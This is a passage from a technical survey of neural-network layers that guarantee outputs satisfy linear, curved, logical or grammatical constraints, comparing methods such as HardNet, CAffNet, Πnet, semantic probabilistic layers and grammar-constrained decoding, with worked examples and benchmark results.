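The drop in error from 1.85 to 0.16 comes from how close the limits are to the right answers. At x = 2, the true value is −2 and the limit requires at most −1.5. A function that was perfect between −1.2 and 1.2 and sat exactly on the limit everywhere else would also have an error of 0.16, so the network probably contributed very little outside the training range. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet-Aff was slightly less accurate than the plain network. In another variant, with two-sided limits and ten training points, the errors were 0.15 and 0.14. The layer reliably prevents violations, but it improves accuracy only when the limits contain information that the training data lack.

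The optimization test is closer to how engineers might use the layer. A conventional solver starts afresh on every problem, whereas a trained network can propose a solution almost immediately, though that solution must also satisfy the limits. The problems had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, so A has as many rows as the rank condition allows. Min and Azizan trained the network on 10,000 problems without giving it any solutions, using the quantity to be minimised as the training error. They switched the layer off for the first 100 rounds because it can weaken the training signal, a problem that *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) also describes.

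HardNet-Aff reached an average value of −14.10, about 1 per cent short of the solver's −14.28, with no violations. It took 6.7 milliseconds to solve the test set, compared with 1,182 for the solver. DC3 also satisfied the limits but reached only −12.57. The plain network's value of −27.43 was far lower than the solver's only because it broke all 50 equalities. Training with the layer took 22 minutes, compared with just over one minute for the plain network, so HardNet-Aff saves time overall compared with the solver only for people who have to solve very many similar problems.

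### More limits than outputs

When A doesn't have full row rank, HardNet-Aff can still run with a more general pseudoinverse that exists for every matrix, but it no longer guarantees outputs within the limits. Even a redundant limit can cause a violation. Suppose a single output has the limits y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2. If the backbone returns 3, meeting the first limit requires a reduction of 2, and meeting the second requires a reduction of 1. The general pseudoinverse averages the two reductions, so the layer subtracts 1.5 and returns 1.5, which breaks the first limit.

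*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the rank condition by splitting the limits into small groups. It writes every limit as an upper bound, so an equality becomes two limits. Apart from one learned term, its layer works as follows.

1. If the raw output satisfies every limit, the layer returns it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists every group of limits that contains no more limits than there are outputs.
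3. For each group, it computes the point nearest to the raw output at which all the limits in the group hold with equality.
4. It discards every point that breaks any of the limits, including those outside the group.
5. It returns the remaining point that is nearest to the raw output.

In the nearly parallel example, the limit y₁ ≤ 0 alone gives (0, 0). The other limit alone gives (1, 0), which the layer discards, and the two together give (0, 100). The layer therefore returns (0, 0), the best answer.

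At least one point always survives if the limits are compatible. A feasible set with flat sides usually has a corner, and one without a corner, such as an endless strip, has a whole line or plane in its boundary instead. In either case, treating some group of limits as equalities defines that corner, line or plane, and every point on it is permitted. The group never needs more limits than there are outputs, so it is on the layer's list.

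The steps above amount to an exact orthogonal projection. The learned term comes from a second network, which shifts each point along the boundary it lies on so that training can find a better permitted output than the nearest one. At a corner the point cannot shift, and the guarantee still holds. However, the shift starts abruptly when the raw output crosses a limit, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a controller built this way may issue commands that change suddenly. HardNet-Aff's output varies continuously as long as the backbone and the limits do.

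The main drawback is the number of groups, which can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m limits. Zhao and colleagues tested the layer on optimization problems with five variables, five inequalities and three equalities, which gave 11 limits and 1,023 groups. For 1,000 problems, CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds, compared with 25,707 for the solver and 1.8 for HardNet-Aff. CAffNet satisfied every limit and reached an objective value of −0.343, close to the solver's −0.349. HardNet-Aff, with eight rows for five outputs, violated nearly all the equalities, by about 0.008 on average. A version of CAffNet with a transformer backbone also satisfied every limit but reached only −0.158, so satisfying the limits doesn't ensure a good solution.

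Another of their comparisons is less fair to HardNet-Aff. It involves a curve with two upper and two lower limits at every input, and HardNet-Aff breaks some of them. But only the lower of the two upper limits and the higher of the two lower limits matter, and these could be combined into a single row, which HardNet-Aff can enforce exactly.

CAffNet can't handle the 100-variable problem that HardNet-Aff solved, because that problem's constraints, written as upper bounds, become 150 limits and form about 10⁴⁵ groups. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents CAffNet-Lite, a faster version that considers only single limits and groups of the largest size. On the five-variable problems, this left 473 groups and cut the time to 714 milliseconds with the same results. For a fixed number of outputs, the number of groups grows only polynomially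 with the number of limits. But the exponent is the number of outputs, so the 100-variable problem would still need about 10⁴⁰ groups.

The shortcut also weakens the guarantee. CAffNet-Lite is certain to find a permitted point only if the feasible set has a corner, although Zhao and colleagues state that it always finds one if one exists. Suppose a network has three outputs, with the limits y₁ ≤ 0, y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ ≤ 5, and the backbone returns (1, 1, 0). Without a learned shift, the three single limits give (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (5, 1, 0), and all three together give (2.5, 0, 0). Each of these points breaks a limit. The first two limits together would give the right answer, (0, 0, 0), but CAffNet-Lite does not try that pair. Giving every output a minimum and a maximum avoids the problem, because the feasible set then always has corners. Controllers usually have such bounds, since motors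 and brakes have limited power.

*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* avoids listing groups by training a second, "safe" network to satisfy the limits at every input. The final output is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. Because the feasible set is convex, giving the safe output enough weight always produces a permitted result, but designers must first find a safe network for the problem. Other designers return to correcting the output in repeated steps. For example, *Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) handles thousands of limits this way, including curved ones, but allows violations within a small set tolerance.

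## Layers that solve an optimization problem for every prediction

A formula for the nearest permitted point exists only for simple feasible sets. When there are many linear limits, listing groups of them, as CAffNet does, takes too long. Curved limits are even harder, since finding the nearest point on an ellipse means solving a fourth-degree equation. For a three-dimensional ellipsoid, the equation has degree six, and there is no general formula for solving equations of that degree.

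A layer can instead run a solver, an algorithm that improves a guess step by step. When the limits are linear, the layer can find the permitted point y nearest to the backbone's output f by solving a quadratic program, which minimises ‖y − f‖² subject to the limits. In *OptNet*, Amos and Kolter (2017) built quadratic programs into networks as layers and showed how to train through them. One of their networks learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules. A layer that learns its constraints enforces whatever constraints training produced, so the designer must fix them in advance to get a guarantee. In *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, Agrawal and Amos (2019) extended the idea to a broad class of convex problems and added it to CVXPY, a Python package for stating such problems.

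General-purpose solvers are slow to run at every prediction and training step, so later designs use simpler iterations and stop them early, but this weakens the guarantee.

### Completing and correcting an output

Suppose that two generators must together supply exactly 10 megawatts, and each can supply between 0 and 6. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) would have the network predict only the first generator's power and compute the second's by subtraction. If the network predicts 9, the second generator supplies 1 and the total is correct, but the first exceeds its limit by 3. DC3 then reduces this excess by gradient descent, recomputing the second generator's power at each step. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess. After ten steps, the number Donti and colleagues used in most of their tests, the first generator still exceeds its limit by 0.32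 megawatts.

The correction is certain to converge for linear constraints if it runs forever, but there is no such proof for nonlinear ones. Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on a power-grid problem with 57 nodes, where the physics of alternating current makes the constraints nonlinear. They report the largest inequality violation as 0.00, but that figure is an average over test cases, rounded to two decimals. In 3 of the 100 cases, DC3 found costs below the solver's optimum, by up to 5.5 per cent, which they attribute to slight constraint violations. In the other 97, its cost averaged 0.22 per cent above the optimum.

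### Alternating between two simple sets

*Πnet*, or Pinet (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025), approximates the orthogonal projection itself. It represents the feasible set as the overlap of two sets that each have a projection formula. One is an affine set, the set of all solutions to some linear equations. The other is usually a box, which gives each variable its own minimum and maximum. For the generators, the affine set is the line y₁ + y₂ = 10 and the box is 0 ≤ y₁, y₂ ≤ 6.

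To enforce limits on weighted sums, l ≤ Cy ≤ u, the layer introduces new variables w, then puts the equation w = Cy in the affine set and the limits l ≤ w ≤ u in the box. Other simple sets, such as certain cones, can replace the box to handle some curved limits.

The layer then alternates between the two sets using the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. It keeps a running point s and repeats three operations:

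1. z = the point of the affine set nearest to s
2. t = the point of the box nearest to (2z − s + 2σf)/(1 + 2σ)
3. s = s + ω(t − z)

The constants σ and ω affect how fast the layer converges. The new variables w have no raw value to stay close to, so the second operation uses just 2z − s for them. After K rounds, the layer returns z.

If the backbone returns f = (10, 2), the nearest permitted point is (6, 4). The iterations below use σ = 0.5 and ω = 1, with s starting at f.

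| Iteration | s | z, on the line | t, in the box | Overload in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 2) | (9, 1) | (6, 1) | 3 |
| 2 | (7, 2) | (7.5, 2.5) | (6, 2.5) | 1.5 |
| 3 | (5.5, 2) | (6.75, 3.25) | (6, 3.25) | 0.75 |
| Limit | (4, 2) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | 0 |

The running point stops changing only when t equals z, and such a point lies in both sets. It is also the point in both sets that is closest to f. The step from (6, 4) back to f is (4, −2), the sum of (−2, −2), which is perpendicular to the line, and (6, 0), which points straight out of the box. Any move from (6, 4) that stays on the line and inside the box therefore leads away from f.

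### Training through the solver

Training the backbone requires computing how a small change in f changes the layer's output. Πnet does this with the implicit function theorem, which uses only the equation that holds at the end of the iterations. Storing every iteration and working backwards through them all would take a lot of memory.

In the example, the final s₂ satisfies s₂ = (s₂ + f₂)/2. Differentiating both sides with respect to f₂ gives ds₂/df₂ = ½ · ds₂/df₂ + ½, so ds₂/df₂ = 1. The same method gives 1 for s₁. Raising f₂ slightly thus moves both entries of s by the same amount, and the nearest point on the line to s stays at (6, 4). In general, if one iteration turns s into Φ(s, f), the derivative D of the final s solves the linear system

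(I − ∂Φ/∂s) D = ∂Φ/∂f.

Πnet solves a version of this system approximately, by default with 25 steps of another iterative method, and uses the last s it computed in place of the true limit. These approximations can make training less effective, but they cannot cause a violation because they are not used to compute the output.

### What holds after K iterations

The iterations converge to the projection, but a deployed layer has to stop after a finite number of them. Every z lies in the affine set, so Πnet's equalities hold after any number of iterations, apart from rounding, but its inequalities hold only to within a tolerance. After three iterations, the generators supply exactly 10 megawatts, but one of them exceeds its limit by 0.75 megawatts. Returning t instead would keep both generators within their limits, but they would supply only 9.25 megawatts.

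A designer can compensate by giving the solver stricter limits than the real ones, but tightening them by the observed error isn't enough. With a maximum of 5.25 instead of 6, the third iteration returns 6.19 for the first generator, because the stricter problem starts further from its solution and so has a larger error. With a maximum of 5, the third iteration returns (6, 4), which is within the real limit. When the limits are tightened by δ, the worst error on the tightened problem must be no more than δ. *A Parallel Dual Fast Gradient Method for MPC Applications* (2015) follows this rule for controllers that plan ahead by optimization. It bases the tightening on the accuracy that its solver can reach in a fixed number of iterations, using a bound computed for the tightened problem.

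Constraints can be tightened only if they leave some slack. Here, the maximum can't be set below 5, because the two generators could then not supply 10. If demand were 12, the only permitted output would be (6, 6), and any tightening would leave no solution. Little slack also makes it harder to bound the number of iterations required. For a related family of solvers, *Rate analysis of inexact dual first order methods* (2013) proves that the violation after k iterations is at most a constant divided by (k + 1)². But its practical estimate of that constant divides by the smallest slack at some known permitted point, so the estimate becomes too large to be useful as that slack approaches zero.

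If the guarantee is to hold for all weights, the error bound also has to cover every output that the backbone could produce, including values that a well-trained backbone would rarely return. When f is (1000, 2), for example, the procedure in the table reaches (8, 2) at the second iteration and stays there until the 248th, which overloads one generator by 2. Clipping f to a fixed range before it reaches the solver makes a worst-case bound possible.

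Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024) show in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* how to compute such a bound exactly. They express K iterations of a solver as linear equations plus yes-or-no choices, such as whether a value gets clipped. A second solver then searches a stated range of problems for the one where the last iteration changes s the most. On problems from network planning, signal processing and control, the resulting bounds were several orders of magnitude lower than those from an established general method. Πnet's operations for linear limits have the form this method requires if the constraint matrix is fixed. With ω = 1, the last change in s is t − z. Since t is inside the box, z can't exceed any limit by more than the size of this change, so a bound on the change also bounds the violation. The search takes a lot of computation, though,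 and Ranjan and colleagues aim at tens of iterations, not thousands.

*Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints* (2021) tightens the constraints during training instead of putting a solver in the finished network. It computes how far the constraints can be tightened and how large the network must be for its worst error to fit within the margin between the original and tightened constraints. The resulting solutions tend to lie inside the feasible set, even when the best solution is on its boundary.

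If the designer already knows one permitted point, the layer can move z towards that point until every limit holds, without needing an error bound. The decision-rule design for linear limits is based on the same averaging idea. For example, moving (6.75, 3.25) towards (5, 5) reaches a permitted output at (6, 4), and the total stays at 10.

### Speed and accuracy

Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3, conventional solvers, and a version of Πnet that replaced its projection with the general solver from the JAXopt library. The small problems had 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and the large ones had ten times as many of each. The researchers counted a solution as optimal if its largest constraint violation was at most 0.001 and its objective value was within 5 per cent of the conventional solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of test problems.

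The table gives median times for problems with a non-convex cost, for which the conventional solver was IPOPT.

| Method | One small problem | 1,024 small problems | One large problem | 1,024 large problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
| JAXopt layer | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 0.002 s | 1.6 ms | 0.02 s |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 0.013 s | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |

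DC3 was faster, but Grontas and colleagues describe its constraint violations and objective values on the large problems as "unacceptably large for any meaningful application". Training diverged on those problems with the default settings, and they had to reduce one step size to 10⁻⁸ to get DC3 to learn anything.

The biggest difference was in training time. On the small problems, Πnet came within 0.22 per cent of the solver's objective value after about 8 seconds of training and within 0.07 per cent after 50. Replacing its projection with the CVXPY-based layer gave nearly the same accuracy, but 25 passes through the training data took about 10 minutes instead of 4 seconds. On the large problems, training with JAXopt took roughly 14 hours.

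How Πnet compares with conventional solvers depends on how many problems arrive at once. IPOPT took about a thousand times as long for 1,024 problems as for one, so it evidently solved them in sequence, while Πnet solved them in parallel on a graphics card. For one small problem with a convex cost, the solver OSQP took 0.6 milliseconds and Πnet took 5.5. A robot that corrects one command at a time also has only one problem to solve at a time, so it would gain nothing from Πnet. For another test, with cone-shaped limits, Grontas and colleagues state that Πnet is faster than the solver SCS on single large problems. Their timings support this only when SCS runs through CVXPY. When called directly, SCS took 10.7 milliseconds, compared with 12.2 for Πnet.

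### Curved limits and obstacles

Πnet requires a convex feasible set. Grontas and colleagues used it to plan paths for up to 15 vehicles at once, with limits on position, speed and acceleration, but they left out collision avoidance. The positions outside an obstacle don't form a convex set, because a straight line between two of them may cross the obstacle.

Min and Azizan's HardNet++ accepts constraints of any smooth shape. At each iteration it approximates every curved limit by a linear one that matches its value and slope at the current point, then applies a softened version of the closed-form correction for linear limits. Let c(y) be the list of limited quantities, J the matrix of their slopes at y, and r(y) the list of violations, positive above an upper bound and negative below a lower one. The update is

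y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r(y).

With ε = 0, this is the HardNet-Aff formula. With a positive ε, steps no longer have to run exactly parallel to the boundaries of satisfied limits. A positive ε also keeps steps short, which matters because the linear approximation is accurate only near the current point. Finally, it makes the matrix invertible even when there are more limits than outputs.

Min and Azizan's theorem concerns V, half the sum of the squared violations. If some permitted point exists, V shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every iteration under these conditions:

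- The slope of V changes at a rate of at most L, and ε is greater than L/2.
- The limited quantities change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in y.
- For some constant μ > 0, ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV everywhere. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it means that V is never flat while a violation remains.

The HardNet++ paper tests its layer on a simulated wheeled vehicle that has to drive around an elliptical obstacle. The network plans ten steps ahead, using 50 variables and 80 constraints, and the layer runs 500 iterations with ε = 0.3. The table compares the network's plans from 100 starting positions with those of a conventional solver.

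| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Worst excess cost | 18% | 122% | 123% |
| Largest violation, equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation, control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation, obstacle | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced by far the best plans, though it still violated some constraints after 500 iterations. DC3 computes some variables from the equations of motion, so it satisfied those equations exactly.

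The theorem doesn't cover this test. One equation requires each heading to equal the previous heading plus the turn, and as written, that equation alone makes L at least 2, so ε would have to be greater than 1. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails. The obstacle constraint is 0.51x² + 0.91y² ≥ 1, and the slope of the left side is zero at the obstacle's centre. If a planned path satisfies every other constraint but has a point exactly there, the update is zero and the path never moves. A path is unlikely to hit the centre exactly, and the update does push out a point slightly to one side. But the vehicle's target lies on the obstacle's axis, so the straight route from the opposite side runs through the centre.

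### Infeasible and ill-conditioned problems

All these layers assume that a permitted output exists. If demand on the two generators rises to 14, Πnet's iteration reaches (7, 7) in the fourth round and stays there. This output meets the demand but overloads both generators, and the algorithm raises no error.

Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond NaN* that qpth, the solver developed for OptNet, returned a wrong answer without warning when a problem's inequalities contradicted each other. CVXPY reported that the problem had no solution. They first noticed the bug in a simulated car that chose its speed from a picture of a traffic sign.

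An attacker can also cause failures deliberately. In some networks, earlier layers compute the matrix of equality constraints from the input, so an attacker can search for an input that makes the matrix singular, for example by turning one row into zeros. The solver then returns "not a number". This attack worked on every picture tried in the car test and in a Sudoku test, although the attacker could change only the picture.

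To prevent a crash, one defence computes the singular values of the matrix and raises any that are less than 1/B of the largest. No attack succeeded against it for values of B from 2 to 200. But raising the singular values changes the matrix, so the solver's answer may not satisfy the original equations, and the layer loses its exact guarantee.

The attack can't change a matrix that the designer has fixed in advance, and the designer can check its condition number before deployment. A poorly conditioned matrix still slows the solver down. On the large benchmark problems, rescaling the rows and columns of Πnet's matrix reduced the number of iterations from 350 to 50.

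Checking the final output against the original constraints takes little computation and would catch all of these failures, but the system then needs a fallback action when the check fails. Wong and colleagues argue that no fixed fallback is safe for a car, because the safest action on a highway depends on whether the car needs to change lanes and how fast the car in front is going.

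## Layers that enforce logical rules and grammars

Layers for discrete outputs, such as labels and words, mostly work by ruling out combinations. They can't make small corrections, as a layer can when it adjusts a power generator's output by a few megawatts. A photograph either gets the label "dog" or doesn't, and one missing bracket can make a whole file unreadable. These layers differ in what they do with the probability that the network had given to the forbidden combinations.

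### Label hierarchies

Many classifiers assign several labels at once from a hierarchy in which, for example, every dog is an animal. The network computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label and assigns the label if its score reaches a threshold. If "dog" scores 0.8 and "animal" scores 0.6, a threshold of 0.7 assigns "dog" but not "animal", which violates the hierarchy.

*Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) prevents this with a layer that replaces each class's score with the highest score among the class and all its subclasses. In the example, "animal" rises to 0.8. Every subclass of "dog" is also a subclass of "animal", so the maximum for "animal" includes all the scores considered for "dog" and can't be lower. This holds for any weights and any threshold. The rule is a linear constraint on two scores, so an orthogonal projection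 would also enforce it, by setting both to 0.7, but a maximum is much easier to compute for thousands of classes.

The maximum can mislead training. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the raw scores are 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "animal". The layer outputs 0.3 for "animal". Training should raise this output, but because it comes from the dog score, ordinary training raises the dog score and leaves the raw animal score unchanged. The effect grows with the number of correct labels that take their score from the same wrong subclass. With ten such labels, training raises the wrong score until it reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed how the training error is calculated. When a label applies to an example, the maximum covers only the subclasses that also apply, so training lowers the dog score and raises the animal score.

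They tested the design on 20 datasets, mostly about the functions of genes, with up to 4,166 classes. It beat four earlier methods on 17 of them. On eight datasets, they also measured the separate effects of the layer and the new training error, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average area was 0.225 when they corrected the scores only after training, 0.237 when they trained through the layer in the ordinary way, and 0.241 when they used the new error. Most of the gain came from training with the layer, unlike with Leino and colleagues' reordering layer.

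### Giving impossible combinations zero probability

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the hierarchy layer to a wider family of rules. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, go further and accept any rule that "and", "or" and "not" can express. Their layer gives a probability to each complete combination of labels y:

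p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x).

Here q is the network's probability for a combination, c is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all combinations. If the network treats "dog" and "animal" as independent, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the layer changes these probabilities as follows.

| Dog | Animal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
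| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.71 |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.18 |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.12 |

The rule excludes 0.32 of the probability, so the layer divides the remaining values by Z = 0.68. The overall probability of "animal" rises from 0.6 to 0.88, and that of "dog" falls from 0.8 to 0.71. The hierarchy layer would leave "dog" at 0.8, but the semantic layer lowers it because "animal" is uncertain.

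Multiplying by zero gives every forbidden combination zero probability, whatever the network's weights are. The only requirement is that at least one permitted combination has a positive probability, since otherwise the normalizing constant Z is zero.

The hard part is computing Z, because n labels have 2ⁿ combinations. Ahmed and colleagues avoid listing them by compiling the rule into a circuit, a graph of sums and products. In the example, either the picture shows an animal, and the dog label is free, or it shows neither:

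Z = 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2) + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Each additional species adds one factor to each product but doubles the number of combinations. The shortcut works because the two terms of the sum can't both be true, so no combination is counted twice, and because the factors of each product involve different labels, so the circuit can sum over them separately. If the network's distribution q is also a circuit and divides the labels in a compatible way, the time to compute Z grows at most in proportion to the product of the two circuits' sizes.

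For some rules, no one knows how to find a small circuit. When q is positive everywhere, Z is positive if and only if some combination satisfies the rule. A fast method for compiling every rule would therefore also solve 3-SAT, the problem behind Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. Ahmed and colleagues ran into large circuits when predicting routes across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. The circuit for "these squares form a valid path" was so large that they abandoned their simpler design, in which the network sets the weights inside the rule's circuit. Instead, they kept the rule's circuit fixed and multiplied it by a separate circuit for the network's probabilities. MultiplexNet, an earlier layer that requires each rule as a list of alternatives, would have needed a list of trillions.

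The table compares the layer with a plain network and with the better of the two penalties tested. "Exact" is the percentage of outputs that matched the right answer completely, and "valid" is the percentage that obeyed the rule.

| Task | Plain: exact / valid | Penalty: exact / valid | Semantic layer: exact / valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path in a 4 × 4 grid | 5.6 / 7.0 | 30.1 / 91.6 | 37.6 / 100 |
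| Ranking four kinds of sushi | 1.0 / 2.7 | 18.2 / 96.0 | 20.8 / 100 |
| Cheapest Warcraft route | 55.0 / 56.9 | 59.4 / 61.2 | 78.2 / 100 |

In the Warcraft test, the plain network classified 97.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for the semantic layer. But one wrong square can make a route invalid, and 43 per cent of the plain network's routes were invalid as a result. The semantic layer produced more exact matches than Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's layer on 11 of 12 hierarchical datasets and about as many on the other. Both layers' outputs always satisfied the hierarchy, but on one gene dataset they were exactly right for only 3.8 and 3.1 per cent of the test examples, respectively.

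### Masks for language models

Language models use a similar idea, called grammar-constrained decoding, on a much larger scale. A model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determines which strings of characters are valid. A common example is the grammar of JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. Major AI services and software libraries can now force a model's output to follow such a grammar.

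*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a way to make a language model's output follow a grammar without retraining the model. At each step, a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking) and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to 1.

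Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) define a correct mask in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. After the text w, the mask allows a token v if and only if some further tokens u make wvu a valid string. It allows the model to stop if and only if w is valid. In a grammar for sums such as (1+2)+3, the mask after "1" allows "+" but blocks ")", because no bracket is open. After "(1" it allows both.

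Computing this quickly is difficult because tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. A single token may hold part of the word "true" or two closing brackets. Fast decoders therefore prepare large tables in advance, which introduces mistakes. Bhat and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some decoders produced invalid strings, some blocked valid tokens, and some never finished preparing their tables even for simple grammars.

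Bhat and colleagues proved one algorithm, GreatGramma, correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They believe it is the first such proof for a whole decoder of this kind. They also found and fixed a bug in the published algorithm that could let an output end partway through a unit. Their theorem assumes that every character is also a token. It also requires a whitespace character that always ends the unit before it and otherwise has no effect. A newline can serve as this character in a JSON-like format, but Python and YAML may not qualify because their whitespace carries meaning. One step of the verified program can take exponential time, and the proof doesn't cover the faster code used in practice.

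### Valid only if finished

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) says that an exact mask guarantees that any completed output belongs to the grammar, but not that the output will be completed or that its content will be right. For example, a record that gives Rome as the capital of France can be valid JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

Services limit the length of outputs, so an output can be cut off before it is complete. Suppose the limit is ten tokens and each bracket is one token. JSON allows lists inside lists, so after five opening brackets the model can still finish with five closing ones. After a sixth opening bracket, it can no longer finish within the limit, but the mask permits that bracket because a valid ending exists beyond the limit.

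*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) lists several well-known decoders that ignore the token limit, including Outlines, XGrammar and GreatGramma. The paper's decoder estimates how many tokens each parser state needs to reach a valid ending and discards any token that would leave too few to finish. The paper proves that this decoder always returns a valid output if the estimate for the starting state fits within the limit. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) does something similar for a simpler class of grammars that includes JSON's.

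*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had small models solve school maths problems inside a JSON record. Even with the mask on, only 88.4 per cent of one model's outputs could be parsed. A correct mask prevents invalid outputs from finishing, so the rest probably reached the length limit before they were complete.

### How masking distorts probabilities

The semantic layer divides once, by the total probability of all valid outputs. A mask divides at every step, by the total probability Zₜ of the tokens it allows there. The probability of a valid output y with T tokens becomes

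P_mask(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

These divisors differ from one output to another, so masking changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The grammar allows 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that picks each digit at random gives every string a probability of 1/32, so dividing once by the total probability of the valid strings would give each of them 1/17.

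With a mask, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. The other 16 strings keep 1/32 each. This makes 00000 16 times as likely as any of the others, even though the model assigned them all the same probability.

An exact correction would multiply the probability of each allowed token by the chance that the unmasked model would then produce a valid output. Here that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the right first-step probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17. Nobody can compute these chances exactly for a real language model, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so there is no small circuit to do the sum.

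Özgü and colleagues estimate the correction with a small model called SHIM. They let the language model write 1,000 outputs without a mask, record which are valid, and train SHIM to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the grammar guarantee still holds. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, it reduced the average KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value with masking alone. The fastest version that used the parser's state took 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking alone did best on one.

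An older remedy, ASAp, samples repeatedly and learns to avoid dead ends. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, it took 16.6 seconds per output and ended further from the correct distribution than plain masking, but they stopped it after 100 samples per grammar, well before it could converge. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) handles rules simple enough for a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It uses the automaton to look ahead, which also guarantees a valid output within any given length limit. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask on and rewards good complete outputs.

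### Effects on accuracy

A distorted distribution doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of the mask from the effect of asking for a format. They gave maths, science and logic problems to six models with downloadable weights. Just asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models they tested lost no accuracy on average from the request alone. But with masking, one of these, gpt-5.4-nano, gained 2.2 points on maths problems in JSON and lost 59.4 in XML.

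Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking itself does no harm. Each Zₜ is at most 1, so if the prompt stays the same, masking can't lower the probability of any valid output, including the right answer when it is valid. In the binary example, 00000 gains all the probability of the invalid strings, and the other valid strings keep their original probabilities. In their tests on 11 models, masking consistently matched or beat unmasked decoding.

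Much of the disagreement probably comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in a broken format, and masking can remove such answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong. Gemma2-9B, one of the models they tested, went from 0 to 86.7 per cent on the school maths problems when they added the mask, because almost none of its unmasked outputs followed the required format. Strict scoring makes sense if the output goes to a program that rejects malformed files, but it is a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

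The largest gains came from masks that contained information about the answer, as with HardNet-Aff's limits. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With a mask that required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". The four-letter requirement raised another model's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 per cent, while enforcing the JSON format alone made no difference.

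Accuracy can also fall sharply when a mask is used. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that the first-attempt accuracy of a model with 405 billion parameters fell from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent with the mask on. By Nguyen and colleagues' argument, a drop this large suggests that the mask blocked correct answers or that something else, such as the prompt, also changed.

The simplest remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that writing an unmasked draft first raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 15.2 to 39.0 per cent on school maths problems with answers in strict JSON. Most of these measurements come from small models, and newer models have overtaken all those tested, so the size of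 the effect in the strongest current systems is unclear.

### Rules about meaning

Some grammars make a system safer. If a model writes database queries under a grammar that contains only commands for reading data, no query can contain a command to delete data. This works because deletion has a fixed name in the query language.

Nobody has a formal definition of harmful text, just as nobody has one for a picture of a cat. A string's characters determine whether it belongs to a grammar, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is harmful. For example, whether "take two more tablets" is dangerous depends on the drug, the patient and how many tablets the patient has already taken.

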